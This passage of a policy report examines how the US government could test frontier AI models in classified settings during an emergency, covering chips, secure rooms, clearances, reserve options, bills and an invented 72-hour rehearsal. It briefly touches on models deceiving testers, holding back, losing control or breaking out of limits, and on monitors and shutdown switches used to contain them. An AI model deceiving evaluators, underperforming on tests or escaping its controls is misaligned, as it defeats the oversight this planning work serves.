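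Other announcements are harder to quantify. Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says* reports that Chris Scolese, director of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, said in May that the agency had built an "Ultra Dense Environment" for experimenting with AI models. It consists of "a series" of graphics processors, which could mean a dozen or several thousand. In July the defence contractor Leidos (2026) and the cloud company CoreWeave said they intended to offer classified AI services, including model evaluation and cyber ranges, in data centres with SCIF accreditation. Those services would come too late for an emergency this year.

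In June, Amazon also announced $1 billion in cloud credits for intelligence agencies. The credits help agencies that lack the budget for cloud computing, but they can't get an agency suitable chips if its classified cloud has none.

### Accredited rooms

A test needs rooms for staff and computers, and rooms for computers are much scarcer. Agencies and contractors have long used SCIFs as offices and meeting rooms, so ten test teams could probably find desks by displacing other users. The four research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors also have secure rooms, but the amount of free space in them isn't public.

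An office SCIF can't house the machines. A single Grace Blackwell rack uses about as much electricity as 100 average American homes, and the cooling system has to remove all of that as heat. Even the smallest emergency in the table, with two-hour attempts, would need 600 chips, or more than eight racks. The government hasn't published how many accredited rooms have the power and cooling for this. A total count of SCIFs wouldn't help much, because it would include thousands of offices.

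Building a new accredited room commonly takes a year or more from design to approval, which is too long for an emergency that lasts weeks. The realistic choices are to use a data centre that already has suitable machines or to install machines in an accredited room with spare power, if one exists.

### Permission to load a model

Even if a machine is idle and has the right chips, it can't be used until officials and the developer agree to put the model on it. In May 2026 OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon didn't include the NSA, so the NSA needed a separate agreement before it could use OpenAI's models. The agency kept its access to Anthropic's model because Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised it despite the Pentagon's supply-chain label. Anthropic and the government were finalising a classified contract that would keep the model away from Americans' data.

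If the government restricted a model in an emergency, as it did with Mythos 5 in June, its own testers could also lose permission to work on it. Parts of the NSA lost access that time, according to Defense One.

The June order should simplify these negotiations, since a developer that has joined the voluntary framework has already accepted general terms. But the best public evidence that the scheme works, the review of GPT-6 Astra, covers only one large developer and one model.

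Security officials also have to approve new software, even on a system they have already accredited. No agency has published how long this takes for a frontier model. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth told the department to be able to deploy companies' latest models within 30 days of public release. If 30 days was a goal even for models the department wanted to use, approval within two or three days would be a large change. Repeated tests in an emergency make the problem worse, because every fix to the weights produces a new file. If officials insisted on approving each file separately, three tests of one model would require three approvals.

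This is the step that a determined official can shorten most. Wiles's authorisation shows that a senior person can settle a contractual obstacle, and accrediting officials can accept a risk for a limited period. Moving faster is risky because the checks exist to keep hostile code off classified networks, and files from a developer under attack deserve extra suspicion.

### Cleared specialists

Testers in a classified facility need both a clearance and the skill to get the best out of a language model, and few people have both. In early 2025 the Defense Department's vetting agency took about eight months on average to process a new Top Secret clearance, although Congress had set a goal in 2004 of 60 days for most clearances. An engineer hired on the first day of an emergency would therefore not be cleared in time to help. The agencies would have to rely on their existing staff, staff from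 the laboratories, and the developers' few cleared employees.

The work grows with the number of attempts. In the example with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each, one model produces 2,000 records. At ten minutes per record, a quick pace for eight hours of activity, reading them takes 333 hours, or about a working week for eight people. Ten models would need about 83 people for that week. If the team read a random tenth of the records, eight people could cover all ten models, but they would miss most of the rare records in which a model nearly succeeded or seemed to hold back. Another AI model could read the records first if it were already approved for the same classified system.

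CAISI is small compared with these numbers. Its staff count isn't public, but the Associated Press reports a budget of $10 million a year, which limits how many people it can employ. If an employee costs $300,000 a year including overheads, that budget would pay for 33 people and leave nothing for computing. Even if all 33 held the right clearances and did nothing else for a week, they could read only about 40% of the records in the example. Its British counterpart, AISI, has a budget about eight times as large, which would pay for more than 260 people on the same assumption.

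The centre has also lost staff, and it has had no permanent director since Burns's successor resigned. That successor was evidently Chris Fall, whom PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* quotes as director in May. An acting director can run routine evaluations, but in an emergency somebody would have to persuade five companies and several secretive agencies to change their plans within a day, which is easier for a person with a permanent post and established contacts.

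The NSA would do much of the work in a cyber emergency, and it has far more people and money than CAISI, but it is reorganising. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026), citing Nextgov/FCW, reports that a new structure with a mission centre for AI was due to start in October 2026 and reach full capacity in January 2027. The change should help eventually, but in an emergency this winter, some of the agency's AI staff would be in new jobs with new managers. The number of NSA employees who can test a frontier model isn't public.

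Private evaluation firms could take over some of the unclassified testing. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, told the Associated Press that this leaves government evaluators with an "unclear mission". It could, however, give cleared staff more time for tests that require classified information. In an emergency, this arrangement would work only if developers gave the firms access quickly, and developers are free to refuse.

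### Test sets

A benchmark takes months to write but can be used on any number of models, so test sets are a bigger worry when an emergency involves a new kind of attack than when it involves many models. The NSA's benchmark presumably covers the attacks its writers expected. If an attacker uses a new method, the existing tasks may not test for it, and experts would have to write new ones while officials wait. If a realistic task takes one expert two days to write and check, twenty tasks would occupy eight experts for a five-day week. The agencies would probably want the same experts to investigate the attack.

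Test sets are a bigger problem outside cyber operations. NSM-25 planned only a pilot for classified chemical and biological tests. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI, to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership*, 2026). It is useful at the start of a crisis because staff can run it without a classified site to see which models deserve a closer look. But because it is public, it can't contain the government's secret knowledge of foreign weapons programmes.

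Nuclear tests depend more on experts questioning the model directly than on a stored question set. If an emergency called for nuclear tests, almost all the work would therefore fall to a small number of weapons scientists, who couldn't easily test ten models in one week.

### Do computers or people run out first?

The best evidence that computing power is the main limit is that the chip shortage had already stopped agencies from testing the newest ChatGPT models. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief data scientist at the NSA, said the intelligence community needs the best chips, models and talent "on a timeline that matches the threat". Extra testers and quick approvals don't help without suitable chips in a classified data centre.

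But the shortage is much less severe for testing than for everyday use. Under the assumptions above, a week-long test of one model takes about 240 chips. Serving thousands of analysts every working day takes many more, and most of the $9 billion seems to be for that. A site with a few hundred suitable chips could therefore test one frontier model, even if it couldn't offer the model to its staff. The NSA's experience with Mythos also supports the other view, because older chips were good enough to run the model and the agency's access depended on a decision by the White House chief of staff.

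Faster approvals save more time when only one or two models need testing, but extra computers save more once models have to queue for them. As an invented example, suppose that permission takes ten days, delivery and installation two, the test seven, and reading the results three. One model then takes 22 days. Doubling the computers halves the test and saves three and a half days, while halving the time for permission saves five. If ten models arrive together and the computers can handle four at a time, testing takes three weeks and the last models finish after 36 days. Doubling the computers then saves seven days, while halving the time for permission still saves only five.

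In a crisis, officials can hurry an approval and take computers from other users, but they can't produce a cleared specialist in a week. The shortage of cleared specialists is therefore probably the hardest limit in an emergency measured in days. The evidence for this is indirect, because no agency publishes how many of these specialists it has.

Taking machines from other users would also disrupt their missions, since every classified computer already has people who depend on it. Using 2,400 of Venado's chips would leave 160 for the weapons scientists at three laboratories. A serious attack would increase other users' demand at the same time. Intelligence agencies use AI models to find intercepted messages that their analysts have overlooked, and they would want those messages urgently after an attack.

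## How could more secure testing capacity be made ready in advance?

Before an emergency, officials have time for slow work such as getting security clearances for specialists, signing contracts with developers and practising the delivery of a model. Other parts of the US government already keep similar capacity in reserve.

### Reserves that already exist

In 1974 someone threatened to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston unless the government paid $200,000. The threat was a hoax, but the improvised search went badly enough that the government formed a standing team, now called the Nuclear Emergency Support Team and run by the NNSA. Many of its members are scientists and technicians who keep their ordinary jobs at the weapons laboratories, train regularly and take turns on call, and the first of them can leave within hours. The same laboratories employ the people a nuclear red team would need,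 so an on-call team of AI testers could work similarly. They would have to practise more often than the nuclear team, though, because AI models change every few months.

In March 2020 the White House, IBM, the Energy Department and others took about a week to set up a consortium that lent supercomputers to pandemic researchers. Scientists applied through a single website, reviewers answered within days, and the members matched each approved project to a machine. The consortium eventually had about 40 members and supported roughly 100 projects. It could move quickly because the machines were already running, their staff were used to outside users, and the work wasn't secret. In 2021 a White House committee proposed a permanent National Strategic Computing Reserve with agreements signed in advance, but it was apparently never set up.

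The Civil Reserve Air Fleet may be the closest precedent for an agreement with a cloud company. Airlines promise planes and crews to the military and in return get preference for the government's peacetime business. They must be ready within 24 hours of being called, or 48 for the largest call-up. In August 2021, six airlines supplied 18 aircraft for the evacuation from Afghanistan. A cloud company could promise to free a fixed number of chips in classified facilities within a day, in return for ordinary government contracts.

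### Six options

No agency has published how long it would take to create test capacity. The lead times below are estimates that assume funding and political approval are already in place.

The government could reserve space in a classified cloud. When a test is needed, the cloud company would move other government users off an agreed block of chips, the developer would deliver its weights to the data centre, and testers would log in from secure offices in several cities. The contract has to specify the type and number of chips, since the newest models may not run on older ones. Officials also need to approve in advance a standard set of software for running models, so that only the model itself is new when a test begins. If the chips are already installed, these preparations might take three to six months. The main danger is that intelligence analysts will need the same chips during a crisis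 and will have more influence than the testers, so the contract should name one official who decides who gets them.

One option is a standing share of a laboratory machine. Under the assumptions used earlier, a week-long test of one model needs about 240 chips, or 9% of the AI superchips in Venado at Los Alamos. Laboratory staff would pause whatever was running on that share, and the weapons scientists who write the questions would already be on site. The NNSA would need a duty roster, and OpenAI and other developers would have to agree to licences that allow red teaming. These arrangements could take two to four months, so this is probably the quickest option. But the share could test only one model at a time, and Venado's chips are a generation old. Another order like the one against Anthropic could also interrupt the work.

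**Rooms and staff at FFRDCs.** The Federation of American Scientists concedes that bringing in these research centres would add time and cost, but considers that manageable because the four it names already work under Defense Department contracts and have secure facilities and technical staff. It proposes using them to check the government's judgements, but the same staff could also add testing capacity. They could work from their own secure rooms through a classified network connected to a reserved cloud, so the weights would never come to the centre. Preparation would take perhaps three to six months and require a contract for on-call work and regular practice on current models. Staff handling nuclear questions would also need access to Restricted Data. Without a reserved cloud, the centres might have desks and testers but no suitable computers. Their best people may also be busy on other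 projects when they are needed.

Manufacturers sell prefabricated SCIFs, which are secure rooms built in a factory and delivered by truck. A government could buy several, install them at sites with guards and classified network connections, and have them accredited before they were needed. Officials accredit a room in its location, including the guards and the alarm response, so a unit kept in a warehouse wouldn't be ready to use the next day. Six to twelve months is a reasonable guess for getting office space ready. Computer rooms are harder, because 240 chips need about 480 kilowatts with cooling, and a new power connection can take longer to get than the room itself. These units make most sense at sites that already have spare power and lack only secure space.

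One option is to send cleared government testers to the developer with the secret tasks on an encrypted drive, so nobody has to deliver the model's weights. Teams could also test five developers' models at the same time on the developers' own machines, while at a government site the developers might have to queue. But cleared testers are scarce, and each site needs its own team. Each developer also needs an accredited room with an isolated set of chips, which could take a year or more to arrange. The option fails if the emergency is an attack on the developer itself, because testers would be carrying government secrets into a building that an intruder might still control.

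One option is a purpose-built national facility, where the government puts chips, practice networks and permanent staff in one place, with enough room to test ten models at the same time. When the extra capacity is needed, the staff stop their routine work and start receiving models. Construction, power and accreditation might take three to five years, and chips ordered at the start could be out of date by the opening, so it would be sensible to order them last and in stages. Permanent staff would stay in better practice than testers called up from a roster. But a power failure, a security breach or a dispute with one agency could stop all testing, which is a reason to keep one of the other options as well.

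| Option | Estimated lead time | Who holds the weights during a test | Shortage it relieves most | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved classified cloud | 3–6 months if suitable chips are installed | Agency, on the cloud company's machines | Computers | Other users refuse to give up the chips |
| Share of a laboratory machine | 2–4 months | Laboratory contractor | Nuclear experts close to a machine | Chips too old for the newest models |
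| FFRDC rooms and staff | 3–6 months | Whoever hosts the computers | Cleared testers | No suitable computers, or staff busy elsewhere |
| Prefabricated SCIFs | 6–12 months for offices, longer for computer rooms | Operator of the site | Secure space | No power, or no accreditation |
| Testers at the developer's site | A year or more | Developer | Computers and delivery time | Secrets exposed to the developer or an intruder |
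| National facility | 3–5 years | Government | All of them, eventually | Out-of-date chips, or one fault stops everything |

The government could combine a reserved cloud, a laboratory share and an on-call roster at relatively little cost, and have them ready within about six months. They would cover the shortage of computers and part of the shortage of people. Developers' own sites are also useful for some cyber tests. A national facility is worth building if several models need classified tests every month, but demand five years ahead is hard to predict.

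### What Congress has proposed

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme offering "standardized and classified testing" of advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, on 29 September 2025. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

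Testers would have to use techniques at least as strong as those attackers are likely to use. Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties, as well as blind evaluations. "Blind" usually means that the testers don't know whose model they have, which would make favouritism harder. Each developer would receive a formal report on its own results. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

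The bill's list of incidents to test for goes beyond weapons to include loss of control, deception by the model, threats to critical infrastructure, and "significant erosion" of civil liberties and healthy labour markets. A classified laboratory has no special advantage in measuring that erosion. The bill's threshold is also crude, because a developer that found a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power would fall below it. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a resolution approving it.

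S. 2938 would require testing but add little capacity. It provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out, and it doesn't specify where the tests would run or how many the department must be able to handle. Ninety days is too short to build anything, so the department would have to start with existing systems such as Venado and the NNSA's cloud. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, although senators can introduce it again.

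The main House bills of 2026 rely more on private reviewers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began in June with a discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which they then split up. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require developers of frontier models to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent verification organisations, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). A private verifier without cleared staff couldn't run a classified test, so the act might reduce the government's unclassified work without adding secure capacity.

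Politico reported that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More than two dozen House members have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction or attackers compromise them. The caucus would assess the causes through its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence. It has no testers of its own, so in an emergency it would have to wait for the same test results as other groups. Senator Warner's S.5061 would make the NSA's review compulsory and so increase demand for secure sites.

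### What the defence bills have enacted

Congress has done more through the annual defence authorisation act. In the act for the 2026 fiscal year, it told the Pentagon to form a task force by 1 April 2026 to promote "sandboxes", which are secure, isolated computing systems where staff can try AI models without affecting live operations. The sandboxes could host a classified test, but Congress mainly wanted staff to become familiar with AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). A separate Pentagon team must write a standard method for assessing the department's models by June 2027 and finish assessing its major systems by January 2028.

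Those assessments would not cover an unreleased model with reduced safeguards and a dozen testers, because a system needs at least 500 users a year to count as "major" and systems used only for research or testing are excluded. A committee of senior officials must also report to Congress on advanced AI by 31 January 2027, but it has no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that the Pentagon had formed it.

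For intelligence agencies, the same act establishes testing standards and benchmarks for publicly available models in classified systems, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* Agencies presumably need these mainly to choose and check models for their own use. Shared benchmarks could still save time in an emergency if staff at every site already knew how to run them on a new installation.

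A provision of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act could slow an emergency test. It bans the Defense Department from using AI from DeepSeek and certain other foreign developers, although the defence secretary may grant case-by-case waivers for purposes including evaluation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. If attackers used a Chinese model, the NSA, which is part of the department, might need a waiver before testing it. Officials could draft one in advance, leaving only the model's name blank.

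Congress had not finalised the act for the 2027 fiscal year by mid-November. According to a Senate Armed Services Committee summary, the Senate version would standardise how the services approve software, commission a study of commercial online software on classified networks, and require a plan for private data centres on military bases. Of these, faster approvals would probably help testers most. A House amendment would add a briefing on delivering classified software with cleared engineering teams, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc Package #1* (2026). Such teams could repair a crashed model on site.

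MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Pentagon has also asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. That would pay for a test facility many times over, though the request isn't specifically for testing. The request depends on a special budget bill that can pass the Senate with a simple majority, and in November voters gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes a growing risk that Congress will simply extend last year's Pentagon funding for a full year. Such extensions normally forbid new programmes, so it would be easier for agencies to use arrangements they can make under existing contracts.

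### Objections to keeping a reserve

**Reserve testing capacity would be expensive and mostly idle.** At an assumed $100,000 per chip, including its share of the building, power and cooling, the 2,400 chips needed to test ten models in a week would cost $240 million. Spread over four years, that is $60 million a year before staff costs, or six times CAISI's whole budget. Routine demand for about two tests at a time would use only a fifth of the chips. If an emergency came once in ten years, the reserve would have to prevent $600 million of damage each time to pay for itself.

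That is a high bar, but not an absurd one. A developer that earns $20 billion a year from a model loses about $385 million for each week it is offline, so clearing it 11 days sooner would cover the cost. The loss to the whole economy would be smaller, because some customers would switch to a rival. The government can also lower the bar by lending the chips to other users on condition that they leave within a day. A reserve of 240 chips would need to prevent only a tenth as much damage. The objection is therefore strong against a large idle facility but weak against reserving a small share of a machine that is already in use.

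Storing many models' weights in one place attracts thieves, so the government should keep the chips ready and the weights elsewhere, even though the weights must then be delivered before every test. A site that kept one model from each of five developers all year would hold 1,825 model-days of weights (a model-day is one model held for one day). A site that received 24 models a year and deleted each after 30 days would hold 720, about 40% as many. An emergency in which ten models stayed for three weeks would add 210. A developer could save some delivery time by storing an encrypted file at the site in advance and sending only the decryption key on the day of the test. This works for models already on sale, but an unreleased model would probably have changed since the file was delivered.

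**The government may use the facility for other ends.** The nuclear emergency teams were set up to find bombs, but press reports in 2005 described them helping the FBI to monitor radiation, without warrants, at more than 100 Muslim sites around Washington. The NSA already uses frontier models in its own work as well as testing them, Defense One reported. S. 2938 would go further by requiring the same programme that could demand developers' weights to draw up options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization".

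A licence can limit each copy to testing, the developer can issue keys that expire, and outside auditors with clearances can check the access logs. These measures would stop staff from gradually using a test copy for everyday work because it is convenient. They would do much less to stop senior officials from deliberately misusing it, since the developer can't see inside the site and the government may have legal powers to override a contract in an emergency. Testing at the developer's own site protects best against such misuse because the government never holds the weights. Developers who worry more about the government than about theft by outsiders will have good reason to prefer it.

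### A 72-hour rehearsal

Contracts and rosters are unproven until someone tests them. In an invented exercise, officials call a developer at 6 p.m. on a Friday. Attackers have shut down a pipeline, and the government wants to know within 72 hours whether the developer's model could carry out the same attack. The developer sends a real file over the real route to the test site, a reserved block of a classified cloud. The file holds an older model already on sale, so a mistake would do little harm.

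The testing has to be narrow to produce a result in time. The testers use 20 tasks modelled on the attack, with ten attempts at each and eight hours per attempt, for a total of 1,600 hours of running time. To finish in 24 hours, they run the attempts in three waves of up to 67 at once. If each copy of the model handles eight attempts at once, they need nine copies and 180 chips.

| Step | Target | Clock at the end | The timer stops when |
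|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 1 hour | 1 | The developer's duty officer has confirmed that the call is genuine |
| Release | 5 hours | 6 | The developer has approved the test, encrypted the file and recorded its hash |
| Journey | 10 hours | 16 | The drive and the key have both arrived, by separate routes |
| Intake | 4 hours | 20 | Site staff have checked the file and matched the hash |
| Loading | 6 hours | 26 | The model answers its first question |
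| Installation check | 3 hours | 29 | Scores on public questions match the developer's |
| Safety check | 3 hours | 32 | Monitors, logs, network limits and the shutdown switch all work |
| Secret tasks | 24 hours | 56 | The last attempt ends |
| Reading | 7 hours | 63 | Five cleared testers have read all 200 records |
| Reply | 4 hours | 67 | Officials and the developer have each received a result they may read |
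| Spare time | 5 hours | 72 | |

The safety check draws on guidance that CAISI, CISA and the NSA published on 16 October. The Vanguard USA reports that the guidance advises operators to confirm that these controls work before they restart AI agents after an incident. It also recommends starting an evaluation only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, so the exercise requires one of those leaders to be reachable at 2 a.m. on Sunday, 32 hours after the call.

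The testers run no secret tasks in those first 32 hours, which are 44% of the total. Staff could easily save some of that time by testing the controls with a small dummy model while the drive is still travelling, which would remove most of the three-hour safety check. Storing the encrypted file on site in advance would save most of the ten-hour journey, if the key could travel faster than the drive. The organisers should record every step separately, because finishing on time is not a useful result if the team skipped the hash check.

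If each of the ten steps has a 95% chance of meeting its target, the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Five spare hours would cover a late courier but not a crashed installation. The organisers should therefore plant a few faults without warning the staff, such as a wrong hash, a missing tester, or an error log that contains part of a secret question. They should time separately how long the staff take to notice each fault and to fix it.

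The first result is provisional. Even if the model fails all 200 attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 1.5% per attempt, by the rule of three used earlier for Anthropic's classifier. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. The real uncertainty is larger, because ten attempts at the same task aren't independent. The reply should therefore read "no success in 200 attempts" and never "safe". If the model succeeds even once, officials have an answer and shouldn't wait for a larger test.

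A last timer runs from when the reply goes out until the site has erased the weights and told the developer so in writing. If a model broke out of its limits during the exercise, the October guidance would advise keeping the weights and the test environment for as long as investigators needed them. The organisers should agree before Friday evening who would decide whether to keep them.
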